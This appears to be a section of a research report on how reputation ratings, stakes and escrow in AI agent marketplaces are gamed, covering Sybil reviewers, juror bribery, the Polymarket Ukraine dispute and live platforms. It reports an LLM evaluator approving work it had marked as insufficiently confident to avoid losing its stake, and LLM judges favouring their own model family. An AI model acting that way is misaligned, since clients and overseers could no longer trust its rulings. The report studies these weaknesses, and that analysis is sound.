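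The test's weak point is that two strangers who bought currency at the same cryptocurrency exchange can have the same first funder, because exchanges commonly pay out many customers' withdrawals from one account. The test leaves out funders that are smart contracts, but an exchange's payout account is usually an ordinary account controlled by a key. Xiong and colleagues describe no exception for exchanges. This is most worrying on Base, where many users are likely to have got their first funds from Coinbase. The flagged shares are therefore best read as the proportion of reviewers with a common source of money, some of whom could be unconnected.

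On Base, the test flagged 713 of the 770 ratings that cited a payment (92.6 per cent), the same share as for ratings with no evidence. Xiong and colleagues conclude that these citations mean little because nobody verifies them. But they also traced 668 of the payments to the escrow contract of Agent Commerce Protocol, a marketplace for agents, so at least 611 of the flagged ratings cite real payments. Some reviewers may have bought from their own agents or cited somebody else's payment. Others may have been real customers whose wallets were set up and funded by one platform.

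The test can also miss Sybils, because a careful attacker could fund each account separately or through a smart contract. Xiong and colleagues found one operator on Base who used a contract to fund eighty reviewer accounts. Each account gave scores of 100 to ten agents, and all but one of the accounts then went silent. The main test would not have linked these accounts because their money came through a contract.

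The flagged reviewers' behavior is stronger evidence than their source of funds. On BNB Smart Chain, one funder funded twenty reviewers who wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, an average of more than a thousand each and nearly three quarters of all the ratings on that chain. Almost three quarters of their scores were exactly 70. Twenty strangers who happened to use the same exchange would not produce that pattern. It looks automated, but 70 is an odd score for someone trying to make an agent look excellent, and a crude evaluation service might produce the same pattern.

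An account that writes many reviews isn't necessarily fraudulent. Liu found that a single address had written 65.8 per cent of the 980 ratings given to the first 10,000 Ethereum agents. "Liveness" was among the most common labels, so the address may have belonged to a service that checked whether agents were online.

### What removing the suspect ratings does

When Xiong and colleagues removed every rating by a flagged reviewer, more than three quarters of rated agents on BNB Smart Chain and Base had no ratings left. Far fewer agents on Ethereum lost all their ratings, partly because the quarter of reviewers who weren't flagged had written most of the ratings there.

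Where an agent had both flagged and unflagged ratings, the change in its score varied by chain:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents with both kinds of rating | 164 | 154 | 2,677 |
| Median change when suspect ratings go | −11.0 points | +9.1 points | +0.2 points |

Ratings on Ethereum fit the usual pattern of self-promotion. Inflation was worst among agents with a valid file and a declared service, which clients would be most likely to hire. Flagged reviewers had rated 81 per cent of these agents. Among those that also had other ratings, removing the suspect ratings lowered the median score by 15.9 points.

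On BNB Smart Chain, the suspect ratings lowered agents' scores. Attacks on rivals could explain this, but so could the many automatic scores of 70, which would lower the average of an agent whose other reviewers gave it 90. On Base, the suspect ratings barely changed the median agent's score. They covered agents with and without services at similar rates, which suggests that somebody was generating activity rather than promoting particular agents.

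The exchange problem makes all these figures uncertain, but the registry's average is a poor guide regardless, because ratings were cheap to post, few in number and almost never tied to a job, whoever wrote them.

### The designers' reply

ERC-8004 has never offered the average as a finished trust score. Ethereum's first draft, from August 2025, said that scoring would "likely occur off-chain", in specialised services that read the public ratings. The deployed contract calculates an average only after the client supplies a list of reviewers to include. SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide* tells developers that each marketplace or search site must decide how to filter and weight the ratings. It suggests, for example, that a client might rely on one known monitoring service to report whether an agent is reachable.

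This answers part of the criticism. A client that reads only reviewers it already trusts can ignore any number of Sybils, and Cheng and Friedman's result requires clients to choose whom to trust. The registry then gives those reviewers a public place to post. But finding reviewers to trust is most of the problem, and the registry gives little help to clients that don't already have them.

Xiong and colleagues reply that the expected layer of services for rating reviewers did not yet exist. Some projects had begun to build parts of it. Helixa calculates its own score for agents on Base instead of using the raw average, but only Helixa's users benefit. RNWY, another scoring service, warns users when an agent's reviews look coordinated. It adds that the agent "may be the beneficiary, the victim, or uninvolved", because anybody can send fake praise to an agent that never asked for it. If clients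 punished agents for suspicious reviews, buying obviously fake praise for a competitor would become a new form of malicious rating.

If a rating doesn't identify a job, an off-chain service also can't determine whether the reviewer was a customer. Xiong and colleagues therefore recommend changing the registry itself to tie each rating to a verifiable payment or task, fix a scale for each label and limit the influence of each principal rather than each address. They also suggest that reviewers post a stake, which they would lose if somebody successfully disputed a rating. That would make fake ratings expensive, but it would require an evaluator to settle disputes, and honest customers might stop reviewing if a mistaken ruling could cost them money. Xiong and colleagues sent their main findings to the Ethereum team behind the proposal and revised the paper in response to its comments.

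### Karma on Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026, has a simpler reputation system. Agents vote on one another's posts and comments, and the votes add to the author's karma. No money is at stake, but one person can run many voters, which is the same weakness an open registry has. The security company Wiz, which found the site's database exposed shortly after launch, reported about 1.5 million registered agents and only about 17,000 human owners, or about 88 agents per owner.

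Ning Li of Tsinghua University documented bot farming on Moltbook in *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026). Four accounts produced about a third of the comments in Li's data, often posting within seconds of one another. Their share fell below 1 per cent after the site's operators intervened. Li measured comments rather than karma, so the finding doesn't show how much of anyone's score was fake. ERC-8004 has no central operator who could intervene in the same way, so nobody can remove a rating or ban a reviewer from its open registry.

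## How are stakes, slashing and escrow gamed?

Posting praise on an open registry costs a fraction of a cent, but a stake puts real money at risk. Cheats in markets that use stakes and escrow therefore tend to look for a prize bigger than the deposit, a judge they can bribe, a complaint procedure they can abuse, or a way into the account that holds the money.

### Prizes larger than the deposit

A $12 stake that deters the forklift agent from faking a report to save $6 won't deter it from taking $500 from a dealer to recommend that dealer's machines. A market usually sets the stake by the price of the job or the money the agent handles, neither of which includes an outside bribe. If the evaluator caught half of all slanted reports, deterring this bribe would require a $1,000 stake on a $10 job.

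The outside gain is easier to estimate in a prediction market, where people bet on events by trading contracts that pay a dollar if the bet is right. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes settling disputed contracts by a vote among people who have posted stakes. The system estimates what a wrong ruling could be worth from the money bet on the contract. It settles the contract by vote only if the stake needed to control the vote is at least that large. The estimate would still leave out bets the attacker had placed elsewhere.

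An agent can also pledge one stake to several services at once, an arrangement called *restaking*. Honest agents like it because they pay for the capital only once. Suppose an agent pledges the same $100 to three services and could steal $60 from each. The stake looks sufficient to each service because it exceeds $60, but an agent that robs all three on the same day gains $180 and loses only $100. To prevent that, the shared stake has to be as large as three separate stakes combined.

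Accidents can also spread between services, because a slashing at one leaves less money to protect the others. *Robust Restaking Networks* (Durvasula and Roughgarden, 2024) showed that a safety margin limits the damage. If every attack costs 10 per cent more than it brings in, a sudden loss of 0.1 per cent of all stake can't cause a total loss of more than 1.1 per cent.

Some misconduct goes unpunished, however large the stake, because no slashing rule covers it. *Low-cost attacks on Ethereum 2.0* (2021) described two attacks that someone with 30 per cent of all stake could carry out. Neither involved signing contradictory messages, so the slashing rules didn't apply. Delaying the network's final confirmation of entries would have cost about $500, and reordering recent entries about $5. Ethereum has since made reordering harder.

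### Buying the judge

If the forklift agent is sure to pass, a fake earns it $6 more than honest work, so it can offer the evaluator anything up to $6. An evaluator with no stake and no reputation has little reason to refuse. If the evaluator posts a stake and audits later expose one corrupt ruling in ten, the stake has to be at least $60 to outweigh a $6 bribe. The market also needs honest auditors.

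Many blockchain systems ask a crowd to vote instead, and pay those who vote with the majority. A voter who expects the others to tell the truth does best by telling the truth too. But voters are paid for agreeing with one another, and *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralised prediction markets, compares this to a beauty contest in which judges try to guess one another's choices.

Buterin (2015), in *The P + epsilon Attack*, described a bribe that exploits this reward and credited the idea to Andrew Miller. Suppose 101 jurors vote on whether the forklift report is fake, which it is, and each juror in the majority earns *P* = $1. The agent's principal promises $1.10 to every juror who votes "genuine", but only if the majority votes "fake". The extra ten cents is the epsilon. A juror now faces these payoffs:

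| | You vote "fake" (true) | You vote "genuine" (false) |
|---|---|---|
| Most others vote "fake" | $1 | $1.10 |
| Most others vote "genuine" | $0 | $1 |

Voting "genuine" pays more whatever the others do. If all the jurors vote that way, the principal owes nothing. The jurors don't have to expect the attack to succeed, because the bribe covers them if it fails. But they must believe the promise, which a smart contract can make credible by locking up the money. Locking up $55 is enough, because at most 50 jurors can be in the minority.

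Buterin's simplest remedy is to take a deposit from every juror and confiscate more of the minority's deposits when the vote is closer. If each juror stands to lose $20 in a close vote, the bribe has to exceed $21, and the principal has to lock up about $1,055 instead of $55. The principal still gets this money back if the attack works, so the remedy only excludes attackers who can't raise that much. Another option is to let each round of voting decide who deserved a reward in the previous round, but an attacker who pays to corrupt one later round can influence all the earlier ones. Jurors might also agree to split their votes so that the truth narrowly wins and nearly half of them collect the bribe, but each juror assigned to vote for the truth would gain by switching to the bribed side.

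Buterin accepted that such votes might work in practice because some people are honest regardless of the payoff. Spreading the votes among more people doesn't necessarily make bribery harder. Newman's *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* studies the bribery of blockchain miners, who compete to add entries to a ledger. Small miners are cheap to bribe because each one barely affects the result and bears little of the damage. But when a few people hold most of the votes, an attacker may need to persuade only two or three of them, or may already be one of them.

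An attacker can also buy votes outright where voting power comes from a token that anyone can trade. The purchase is expensive, but the attacker still owns the tokens after the vote. Defenders argue that a corrupt ruling would destroy the token's value and so punish the attacker. Liu and colleagues object that this loss isn't tied to the attacker's gain from a particular contract and doesn't compensate the victims. *SoK* points out that a fall in the token's price would also make the next attack cheaper.

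### The Ukraine minerals contract

Polymarket, a large prediction market, settles disputes through a token vote run by UMA. In 2025 anyone could propose the outcome of a contract by posting a $750 bond. According to the trading site NexusFi, others have two hours to object by posting a matching bond. The first objection restarts the process, and a second sends the question to holders of the UMA token. They submit sealed votes, reveal them later, and lose part of their stake if their side loses. About 1.5 per cent of proposals are disputed, and a vote takes two to four days, according to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026).

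In March 2025 this process settled a contract on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. Trading in the contract totalled about $7 million. *Polymarket, UMA Communities Lock Horns After $7M Ukraine Bet Resolves* (Malwa, 2025) reported that the price of a "yes" implied a 9 per cent chance on 24 March and 100 per cent a day later, although no deal existed. Somebody had proposed "yes" too early, others had objected, and the token holders had upheld it. The two countries signed an agreement on 30 April, a month after the contract's deadline.

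Many traders blamed a large token holder. *Polymarket Suffers UMA Governance Attack* identified an account called BornTooLate.eth, which had voted "yes" and was one of the five largest stakers, with about 1.3 million UMA tokens worth more than $2 million. But the most successful trader on the contract made only about $55,000, and the biggest loser lost about $73,000. A holder with $2 million in tokens would have risked a lot for a modest gain, unless it had spread its bets over many accounts. Voters might also have known that "yes" was wrong but expected the large holders to choose it, in which case they would have lost money by voting "no".

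Polymarket admitted the contract had settled too soon and promised clearer rules, but it stood by the vote and refused refunds, saying this was not a "market failure". In May 2025 UMA began showing Polymarket's clarifications inside its voting application so voters would see them before deciding.

The larger change came on 6 August 2025, when UMA's token holders voted to let Polymarket restrict who could propose outcomes. The Block's *UMA's oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* reported an initial list of 37 addresses and complaints that the change centralised the system. UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) reported that after the first month incorrect proposals had fallen by 59 per cent and disputes by 68 per cent. This is plausible, since Liu and colleagues found that more than half of the disputed proposals were made before the time set for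 settlement. But anyone can still object to a proposal, and the text of the change, *UMIP-189* (Poettcker, 2025), left the final decision on disputes with UMA's stakers, who would therefore also decide another case like the Ukraine contract.

Voting power has remained concentrated. *SoK* found that five wallets controlled 45.6 per cent of the votes and thirteen controlled more than 65 per cent, enough to pass a ruling. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck* (Dina, 2026) reported that nine holders had half the votes in June 2026. They had to decide whether an interim agreement between the United States and Iran counted as a "permanent" end to hostilities.

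Some of the UMA voters who decide Polymarket disputes also bet on the results. Finance Magnates' *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* summarises a *Wall Street Journal* analysis that linked at least 60 per cent of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. In about one dispute in five, at least one voter had money on the result. This shows a conflict of interest, but not that those voters changed any outcome. *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) reports a lawsuit alleging that the process is open to manipulation. According to The Paypers' *Polymarket overhauls exchange infrastructure*, Polymarket plans its own token, which might replace UMA's vote. A new token would have the same weakness if a few bettors held most of it.

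Liu and colleagues would keep the vote for routine disputes and let anyone who posts a bond appeal to a more trusted reviewer. The reviewer could slash the stakes of those who voted wrongly and use the money to compensate the people they harmed. In simulations with past Polymarket data, 99 per cent of the contracts that the system accepted needed no more than about $120 each in rewards to attract enough voters. That is cheap for a contract worth millions but far too much for a forklift report. The design also requires people to trust the reviewer to be honest, and token votes were meant to make that kind of trust unnecessary.

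### Harming an honest party

The documentation for Solidity, the main programming language for Ethereum's contracts, includes a defence against clients who reject good work to avoid paying for it. It needs no evaluator. Both sides deposit twice the price, so for a $10 report each deposits $20. When the client confirms delivery, it gets $10 back and the provider gets $30, which is its deposit plus its fee. If the client never confirms, all $40 stays locked permanently, so the client can't profit by refusing to pay for a good report.

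A client who receives a fake report still does better to confirm it, because confirming returns $10 and refusing returns nothing. A provider that expects clients to act in their own interest can therefore send junk. A client can try to deter this by threatening to refuse anyway, but a client with a good report can use the same threat to demand a $15 side payment.

*Griefing* is harming someone else at some cost to oneself. In this contract, a client who refuses to confirm gives up $10 and costs the provider $30, so the provider loses $3 for every dollar the client gives up. A larger deposit from the provider increases this ratio.

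Griefing can also be a business strategy. *Discouragement Attacks* (Buterin, 2018) analyses attackers who reduce other validators' income, even at a loss to themselves, so that those validators leave. With fewer competitors, the attackers may then earn more or find it easier to take over the network. In an agent market, a large provider could hire its small rivals through anonymous accounts and reject everything they delivered.

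Markets can discourage false accusations by requiring the accuser to post a bond. Suppose a client who complains about a $10 report gets the payment and the bond back if the evaluator agrees, and otherwise forfeits the bond to the provider. If the evaluator wrongly rejects 5 per cent of honest reports, a bond of 53 cents makes false complaints unprofitable on average. If it wrongly rejects 20 per cent, the bond has to be $2.50. But if the evaluator catches only half the fake reports, a bond above $10 makes complaining unprofitable on average even for a cheated client. A poor evaluator leaves a narrow range of bonds that deter false complaints without also deterring honest ones. The calculation also leaves out griefers, who are willing to lose the bond.

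A fixed bond suits some disputes better than others. Polymarket's $750 bond was tiny compared with the $7 million traded on the Ukraine contract, but it would have been far too much for someone with a $50 bet. Proposers can also lose a lot. Before the whitelist, two of them lost a combined $32,250 in disputes, equal to 43 bonds of $750, according to Polymarket Guide's *Securing the Oracle*.

An appeal can correct a bad ruling, but it costs money. If the first appeal costs $5 and the fee doubles each time, four appeals cost a total of $75 in a dispute over $10. A rich client could keep appealing until the provider gave up. Refunding the winner's fees makes an appeal worthwhile for a provider with a strong case, if it can pay the fees up front.

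Time limits prevent endless delay, but they also determine who benefits from stalling. ERC-8183 automatically refunds the client if the evaluator hasn't ruled by the deadline, so a dishonest client gains if it can hold up the ruling until then. A market could pay the provider by default instead, but then a provider who delivered fake work would earn the full fee whenever the client was too busy to check it. Short objection periods favour whoever acts while others are asleep, and long ones make honest providers wait for their money.

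### The party that holds the money

A company or individual that holds escrow can disappear with it, as the operators of several illegal online markets have done. One protection is a shared account that needs two of three keys to release the money, with the client, the provider and an arbiter each holding one. The arbiter can't take the money alone, but can still collude with one of the others.

Using a smart contract for escrow avoids the risk that the escrow holder will run off with the money, but the contract's code may contain mistakes. In June 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund run by a contract on Ethereum, and drained about 3.6 million ether, then worth more than $50 million. Most of Ethereum's users agreed to change the ledger and return the money, but they would be unlikely to do that for a $10 theft. In November 2017 somebody disabled a piece of code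 that many wallets made by the company Parity depended on, which made more than 500,000 ether inaccessible without benefiting anyone.

Audits reduce this risk. OpenZeppelin (2025) examined the new UMA contract for Polymarket and reported 46 issues, including one critical and two of high severity. The developers fixed those three. ChainSecurity, another auditing company, warns in its *Polymarket UMASportsOracle Audit* that audits can't uncover every vulnerability. If one contract holds the money for every job, the risk also grows with the market's success, because an attacker who would ignore a $10 escrow might spend months on a contract holding 100,000 of them.

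Someone may also have legitimate power to change the rules. According to OpenZeppelin's *UMA OOReporter Audit*, the managed version of UMA's system includes controls over bonds, time windows and lists of approved proposers. These controls help fix mistakes quickly, but the people who hold them need oversight, much as a human escrow agent does.

### When can an attack be made expensive?

Attackers can also target the ledger that a blockchain market runs on. If they can make it show two contradictory histories, they can spend the same stake or payment twice. *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* (Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2024) examines when a system that anyone can join under any number of names can make such an attack expensive.

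They wanted the attacker to pay without honest participants losing money too. Bitcoin shows why this is difficult. Its miners use specialised machines, and an attacker still owns those machines after an attack. They lose their value only if the currency collapses, which also ruins the honest miners. Stakes seem better because a program can confiscate the attacker's and leave the rest alone. Budish and colleagues call a system that achieves this "expensive to attack in the absence of collapse". Whether it is possible depends on how much the attacker controls and on how reliably messages and participants turn up:

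| Conditions | Result |
|---|---|
| Messages arrive within a known time, but honest participants may go offline without warning | Impossible if the attacker controls at least half of the resources |
| Honest participants stay online, but messages may be delayed for an unknown time | Impossible if the attacker controls at least a third |
| Honest participants stay online and messages arrive within a known time | Possible with stakes if the attacker controls less than two thirds |

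Roughly, slashing works only if honest participants see proof of a fault and agree on whom to punish before the attacker can withdraw its stake. Long delays and absent participants can prevent that, however large the stakes are. A big enough attacker can also control the process meant to punish it.

These results concern contradictory ledgers, where a cheat leaves signed evidence. A wrong ruling on a forklift report leaves no such evidence, because a bribed juror and a mistaken one cast the same vote. So even if the underlying ledger is secure, the favourable result in the last row doesn't protect the rulings of a market whose evaluators judge quality.

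### Agents that fail together

A stake sized for one agent's mistakes may be far too small when many agents make the same mistake at once. Suppose a thousand agents each have a 1 per cent chance per month of a fault that costs a client $100. If the faults are independent, clients lose about $1,000 in a typical month. If all the agents run on one model and fail together when an update goes wrong, clients lose nothing in most months and $100,000 in a bad one. The average loss is the same, but if each agent has staked $12, only $12,000 is available to compensate clients.

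Shared dependence is already common. *TRUST* notes that thousands of applications fail at once when a major AI provider has an outage. It also cites evidence that language models used as judges favour work from their own model family. An evaluator built on the same model as the agents might therefore miss the same errors they do, and so pass the faulty work without slashing anyone.

Ethereum punishes validators more heavily when many are slashed together, on the reasoning that an attack on the ledger needs many validators, while an isolated fault is probably an accident. Each slashed validator loses a small amount immediately. It later loses a further percentage of its stake, equal to three times the percentage of all stake slashed within about 18 days before or after its own slashing. If the network slashes 1 per cent of all stake in that period, each offender loses 3 per cent of its own,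 and if it slashes a third, each loses everything. For the 39 validators that Ankr accidentally ran on two systems, this extra penalty would have been about 0.01 per cent of their stakes, because they were such a small part of the network.

The same rule would be harsh in an agent market. If a third of all agents used one popular model and a bad update made them invent prices for a week, they would all lose their whole stake, although none of their principals had meant to cheat. The threat would encourage principals to choose less common models, which would make the market less vulnerable to one model's failure but would also push some principals towards worse models. Principals could estimate the risk only if they knew which models everybody else was using.

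### Who can't pay to enter

Stakes exclude people who are honest but short of cash. A large company that borrows at 1 per cent a month would pay $3 to lock up $300 for a month on the forklift job and earn $4. A hobbyist who borrows at 5 per cent would pay $15 to earn the same $4. A market with high stakes may therefore fill up with well-financed agents rather than careful ones.

A lender could put up the money for a newcomer. The lender would lose that money if the agent cheated, so it would want to know who the agent's principal was and how the agent had performed before. An anonymous newcomer with no record would probably get no loan, or only a very expensive one.

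Wealthy participants can also buy influence over rulings wherever votes are weighted by stake, as they are at UMA and among the validators that score work on Bittensor, a network that pays for AI services. *TRUST*, which also weights its auditors' votes by stake, guarantees correct results only while dishonest participants make up no more than 30 per cent. Five wallets held more than 30 per cent of the votes at UMA in 2025.

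## What have agent platforms with stakes and escrow shown so far?

Live agent markets mostly handle very small jobs. By 21 October 2026, ASPERN, an analytics site that reads public blockchain records, had counted 412,718 jobs between agents on the Base blockchain, which had settled about $1.0 million, an average of $2.42 each. Few of the attacks described so far would be worth the effort at that price, so an absence of visible fraud is weak evidence that stakes and escrow work.

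| | Jobs on Base | Olas | Cardano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | 412,718 jobs | 3,390,887 paid requests | 29,784 escrows |
| Agents offering work | 1,176 listed on Virtuals' protocol | 88 | 187 |
| Money settled | $1.0 million | Not given | Not given |

ASPERN's overview has no count of disputes, refunds or slashes for any of these markets, so we can describe how much they are used, but not how often clients were cheated or how often a penalty followed.

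### Virtuals: escrow with an evaluator

Virtuals is a platform where people create and fund AI agents, and its Agent Commerce Protocol (ACP) handles jobs between them. The client locks its payment in escrow, the provider delivers the work, and an evaluator approves or rejects it. According to Xiong and colleagues, every ACP job on Base settles through one shared contract, which deducts fees for the platform and the evaluator before paying the provider. If the evaluator rejects the work, the provider isn't paid and loses whatever it spent on the job. ERC-8183, a draft standard that Virtuals staff helped write, doesn't require providers to post a stake.

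Print Money Lab's *ACP Agent — Episode 4* (2026), a developer's account of using the protocol, describes a request that locked only one cent.

Virtuals also screens providers. Print Money Lab's *ACP Agent — Episode 5* (2026) describes a manual review by Virtuals' team that agents must pass to "graduate". Before applying, a developer can pay ten cents for an automated test, which sends the agent valid and invalid requests and checks that it handles both correctly. The author, who developed an agent, failed the evaluation four times. If ACP's agents behave well, this screening may explain it as much as the escrow does.

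The escrow contract carries out the evaluator's decision. In *SoK: Decentralized Agent Economic Infrastructure* (2026), Sun, Xiong and colleagues ran the unmodified ERC-8183 escrow on a private test network, with tasks whose answers a program could check. They set some evaluators to approve wrong answers, reject right ones or do nothing. When these evaluators had full control over the ruling, they released payment for all 12 wrong submissions and only 8 of 16 correct ones. When the contract had to verify the answer before paying, no wrong submissions were paid, but half of the correct ones still went unpaid because the evaluator could do nothing. All 16 correct submissions were paid once the provider could start the check itself.

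That repair works only if a program can check the answer. For work that needs judgement, Sun and colleagues had 14 language models assess 120 answers that people had already rated for helpfulness. They treated 72 of the answers as too poor to approve and 48 as good enough. The four Qwen models they compared in detail differed mainly in how strict they were:

| Evaluator | Poor answers it did not approve | Good answers it did not approve |
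|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B | 21% | 8% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 61% | 35% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 74% | 40% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 78% | 52% |

For the forklift job, the false-alarm rate can be at most 40 per cent of the detection rate. The 2B model is exactly at that limit, and the other three are over it. However, an invented report may be easier to recognise than a mediocre answer. Three of these models are also small, so a stronger evaluator might do better.

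Larger committees were barely better at rejecting poor answers. Sun and colleagues formed majority-vote committees of one, three, five and seven models, and the median committee of each size approved 44 or 45 of the 72 poor answers. Five of the eight models in the pool approved more than half of the poor answers on their own, so committees drawn from the pool usually did too.

Requiring evaluators to put up a stake can introduce errors. In the discussion forum for ERC-8183, the standard by Crapis and colleagues, developers described a trial in which evaluators lost money if they hadn't ruled by the deadline. One evaluator approved a job despite recording its confidence as "insufficient". It could not abstain without losing part of its stake.

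### Claims, counts and self-trading

Virtuals reported $470 million of "agent GDP" and 1.77 million completed jobs by February 2026. Both figures are self-reported, as Vaughn (2026) points out in *The Machine as Buyer*. ASPERN's count eight months later includes less than a quarter as many jobs and only about $1 million. The average is about $266 per job in Virtuals' figures and $2.42 in ASPERN's.

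The two counts differ in scope. ASPERN's covers only Base, but according to Datawallet's *What is Virtuals Protocol?*, Virtuals also operates on Ethereum, Solana and other networks. "Agent GDP" may also include money that agents move for clients, such as the full value of a trade for which they charge a small fee. The team behind ERC-8183 put agent-to-agent transactions on the platform at over $3 million, a figure that *SoK: Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce* calls unaudited but indicative of the scale. That is much closer to ASPERN's total than to $470 million.

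Some of the jobs may also come from agents trading with themselves. Vaughn reports that Virtuals runs a $1 million monthly incentive programme for agents that earn revenue, and warns that such incentives make it profitable to simulate commerce. That monthly amount is about equal to the total value of all the payments between agents that ASPERN has counted on Base.

Suppose such a programme shared $1 million a month among agents in proportion to their sales, and the platform kept 10 per cent of every payment. A principal that hired its own agent would lose ten cents of each dollar to the platform. If monthly sales totalled $2 million, that dollar would also earn it about 50 cents in rewards. Self-trading would remain profitable until total sales reached $10 million a month, when the reward for an extra dollar would fall to ten cents. The programme's actual rules may divide the money differently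 or exclude suspicious sales.

*How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the number of x402 payments can't be used to measure adoption, because the payments are almost free to fake. The service that processes a payment covers the network fee, and nothing on the blockchain identifies who controls the paying account, so one person can send the same dollar back and forth many times.

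ASPERN found that 572,437 addresses had ever made an agent payment. Just 2,927 of them accounted for 78 per cent of all payments, while 59 per cent of the addresses had paid only once. ASPERN could match only 1,080 of the addresses to a named agent. The busiest accounts might belong to companies with heavy automated workloads or to people generating fake activity, and payment counts can't distinguish between the two.

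### Olas: rewards for staying active

Olas is a network where agents pay other agents for answers and services. ASPERN counted 3.39 million paid requests there and only 88 suppliers, an average of about 38,500 requests each. It counts deliveries separately, so a paid request isn't necessarily a completed job.

Olas also offers staking, in which owners lock up tokens and earn rewards if their agents meet an activity target. This stake serves a different purpose from the $12 deposit on the forklift job. It gives the owner a reason to keep the agent running, but no reason to make it do good work unless the target measures quality.

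If the target counts requests, owners can farm the reward by having their agents buy answers they don't need. Suppose an agent has to buy 60 answers a week at one cent each to earn a reward worth $5. The owner spends 60 cents and gains $4.40, before the cost of its capital, even if nobody reads the answers. The payments and deliveries would be real, and the supplier might be honest. But because the buyer never wanted the answers, nobody would complain about bad ones, and the supplier would have no reason to improve them.

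A stake can therefore increase the number of trades while making the dispute rate less informative. A researcher could estimate how many of Olas's requests are made for the reward by comparing agents that have just met their weekly target with agents still short of it. If agents stop making requests as soon as they reach the target, most of their requests were probably for the reward.

### Cardano and OKX

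On Cardano, another public blockchain, ASPERN counted 29,784 escrows between agents since June 2025. Only 164, or 0.6 per cent, were still open. That suggests money rarely gets stuck, but it doesn't show how many clients were satisfied, because an escrow closes whether the provider is paid or the client is refunded.

The number of agents is small. ASPERN's Cardano data shows 265 ever created, of which 78 had deregistered, leaving 187. Some owners of the deregistered agents may have given up or cleaned up old tests, and others may have returned under a new name to escape a bad record. The deregistration count doesn't distinguish between these cases.

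The cryptocurrency exchange OKX launched its own marketplace in June 2026. According to PYMNTS's *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business* (2026), agents there can hire each other and settle payments on their own. OKX's payment protocol covers negotiation, subscriptions and escrow as well as single payments. ASPERN's October overview has no figures for the marketplace, so there is no independent count of its jobs to compare with other platforms' counts.

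Sun and colleagues examined whether twelve systems and standards, including OKX's protocol, ACP, Olas and Bittensor, limit the acceptance of work that doesn't meet the agreed requirements. None did so fully. Seven did so only under extra conditions, such as trusting a piece of hardware or an outside challenger, and five didn't at all. Some of those five only handle payments and were never meant to judge work.

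### Deposits to claim a task

A few small platforms require agents to pay a deposit before starting work. On ClawTasks, which opened in early 2026, an agent had to stake 10 per cent of the bounty to claim a task. BestHub's *Clawdbot Evolves* reports that the agent got its stake back with the reward if it succeeded, and lost it if the client rejected the work or the time ran out. The trial of paid tasks seems to have been short. StartClaw's unofficial guide, *ClawTasks quick start* (2026), reports that by 7 February ClawTasks described itself as offering only free tasks. Free tasks have no bounty on which to base a stake, so ClawTasks left little evidence about deposits.

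Claw Earn, run by the directory AI Agent Store, makes the deposit smaller as an agent builds a record. AI Agent Store sets it at 30 per cent of the task's price for the first completed task, 20 per cent for the next two and 10 per cent after that. The buyer approves or rejects the work and has to give a rating either way. On a $10 forklift report paid from escrow, and leaving out the platform's fees, the deposit would affect deterrence as follows:

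| Stake | Share of fakes the buyer must catch |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| $1 (10%) | 55% |
| $2 (20%) | 50% |
| $3 (30%) | 46% |

Even the largest deposit adds little to the escrow. The design still makes sense because established agents, unlike newcomers, have a reputation to lose. Similarly, in Gatta and colleagues' model, an agent that cared about future business needed a much smaller stake.

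On Claw Earn, new agents can start tasks worth up to $100 without the buyer's approval. After three ratings, an agent that averages below three stars needs approval for every task, according to AI Agent Store's *Claw Earn Marketplace*. A principal could avoid that restriction by opening a new account, but it would have to pay the 30 per cent deposit again. On a $10 task, that is only $2 more than an experienced agent's deposit, and an honest worker gets it back, so starting over costs little.

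Many of the tasks are easy, and some would be hard to fail. Posters on Claw Earn have asked agents to register for a security product, install its starter kit and write "honest feedback", or to publish a link to a website. Such tasks could produce a long run of approvals even if the deposit had no effect. They also let agents build a record with little effort before taking something valuable.

Another platform, ClawQuests, requires both a stake and an ERC-8004 identity. The ClawHub directory labels its *ClawQuests* listing "suspicious" because its security scan found sensitive or high-impact capabilities in the software that agents install to join. The label doesn't prove that the platform is malicious, but an agent that can post its own stake has to control a wallet, and giving it a stranger's instructions puts more than the stake at risk.

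AIGEN, which runs a bounty protocol, decided against deposits. Its *ELO vs stake-weighted reputation* (2026) argues that a newcomer without capital should be able to compete by submitting good work. AIGEN starts every agent at a score of 1,000 and raises or lowers it after each job, with separate scores for different kinds of work. It acknowledges that an agent could complete ten trivial jobs and cheat on the eleventh, and that a cheat would lose points but no money. AIGEN published this as a design argument and gave no results.

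### What a low dispute rate could mean

If one of these platforms published a dispute rate of 0.5 per cent, it could mean that providers were honest, that jobs were too simple to fail, or that many buyers and sellers were the same people. Disputes can also be rare because the payments are too small to be worth contesting, since few clients would spend ten minutes disputing a $2 charge.

These explanations lead to different predictions. If jobs are too easy to cause many disputes, disputes should rise as agents take on larger and harder ones. If self-trading is common, activity should fall sharply when a reward programme ends. If stakes are keeping providers honest, hidden checks on completed jobs should find less bad work where stakes are higher. The aggregate counts don't allow any of these comparisons.

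None of the platforms assigned stakes or escrow to agents at random, so comparing platforms wouldn't settle the question either. ACP has a manual review, Olas pays for activity and Claw Earn lists very simple tasks, any of which could affect how agents behave. Comparing agents before and after Claw Earn lowers their deposit looks more promising, because the changes come at fixed points in an agent's career. But an agent on its fourth task also has a record to protect, and the worst agents may already have left. A better test would randomly ask some newcomers for a 10 per cent deposit and others for 30 per cent, and keep everything else the same.

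### Bittensor: judging by stake

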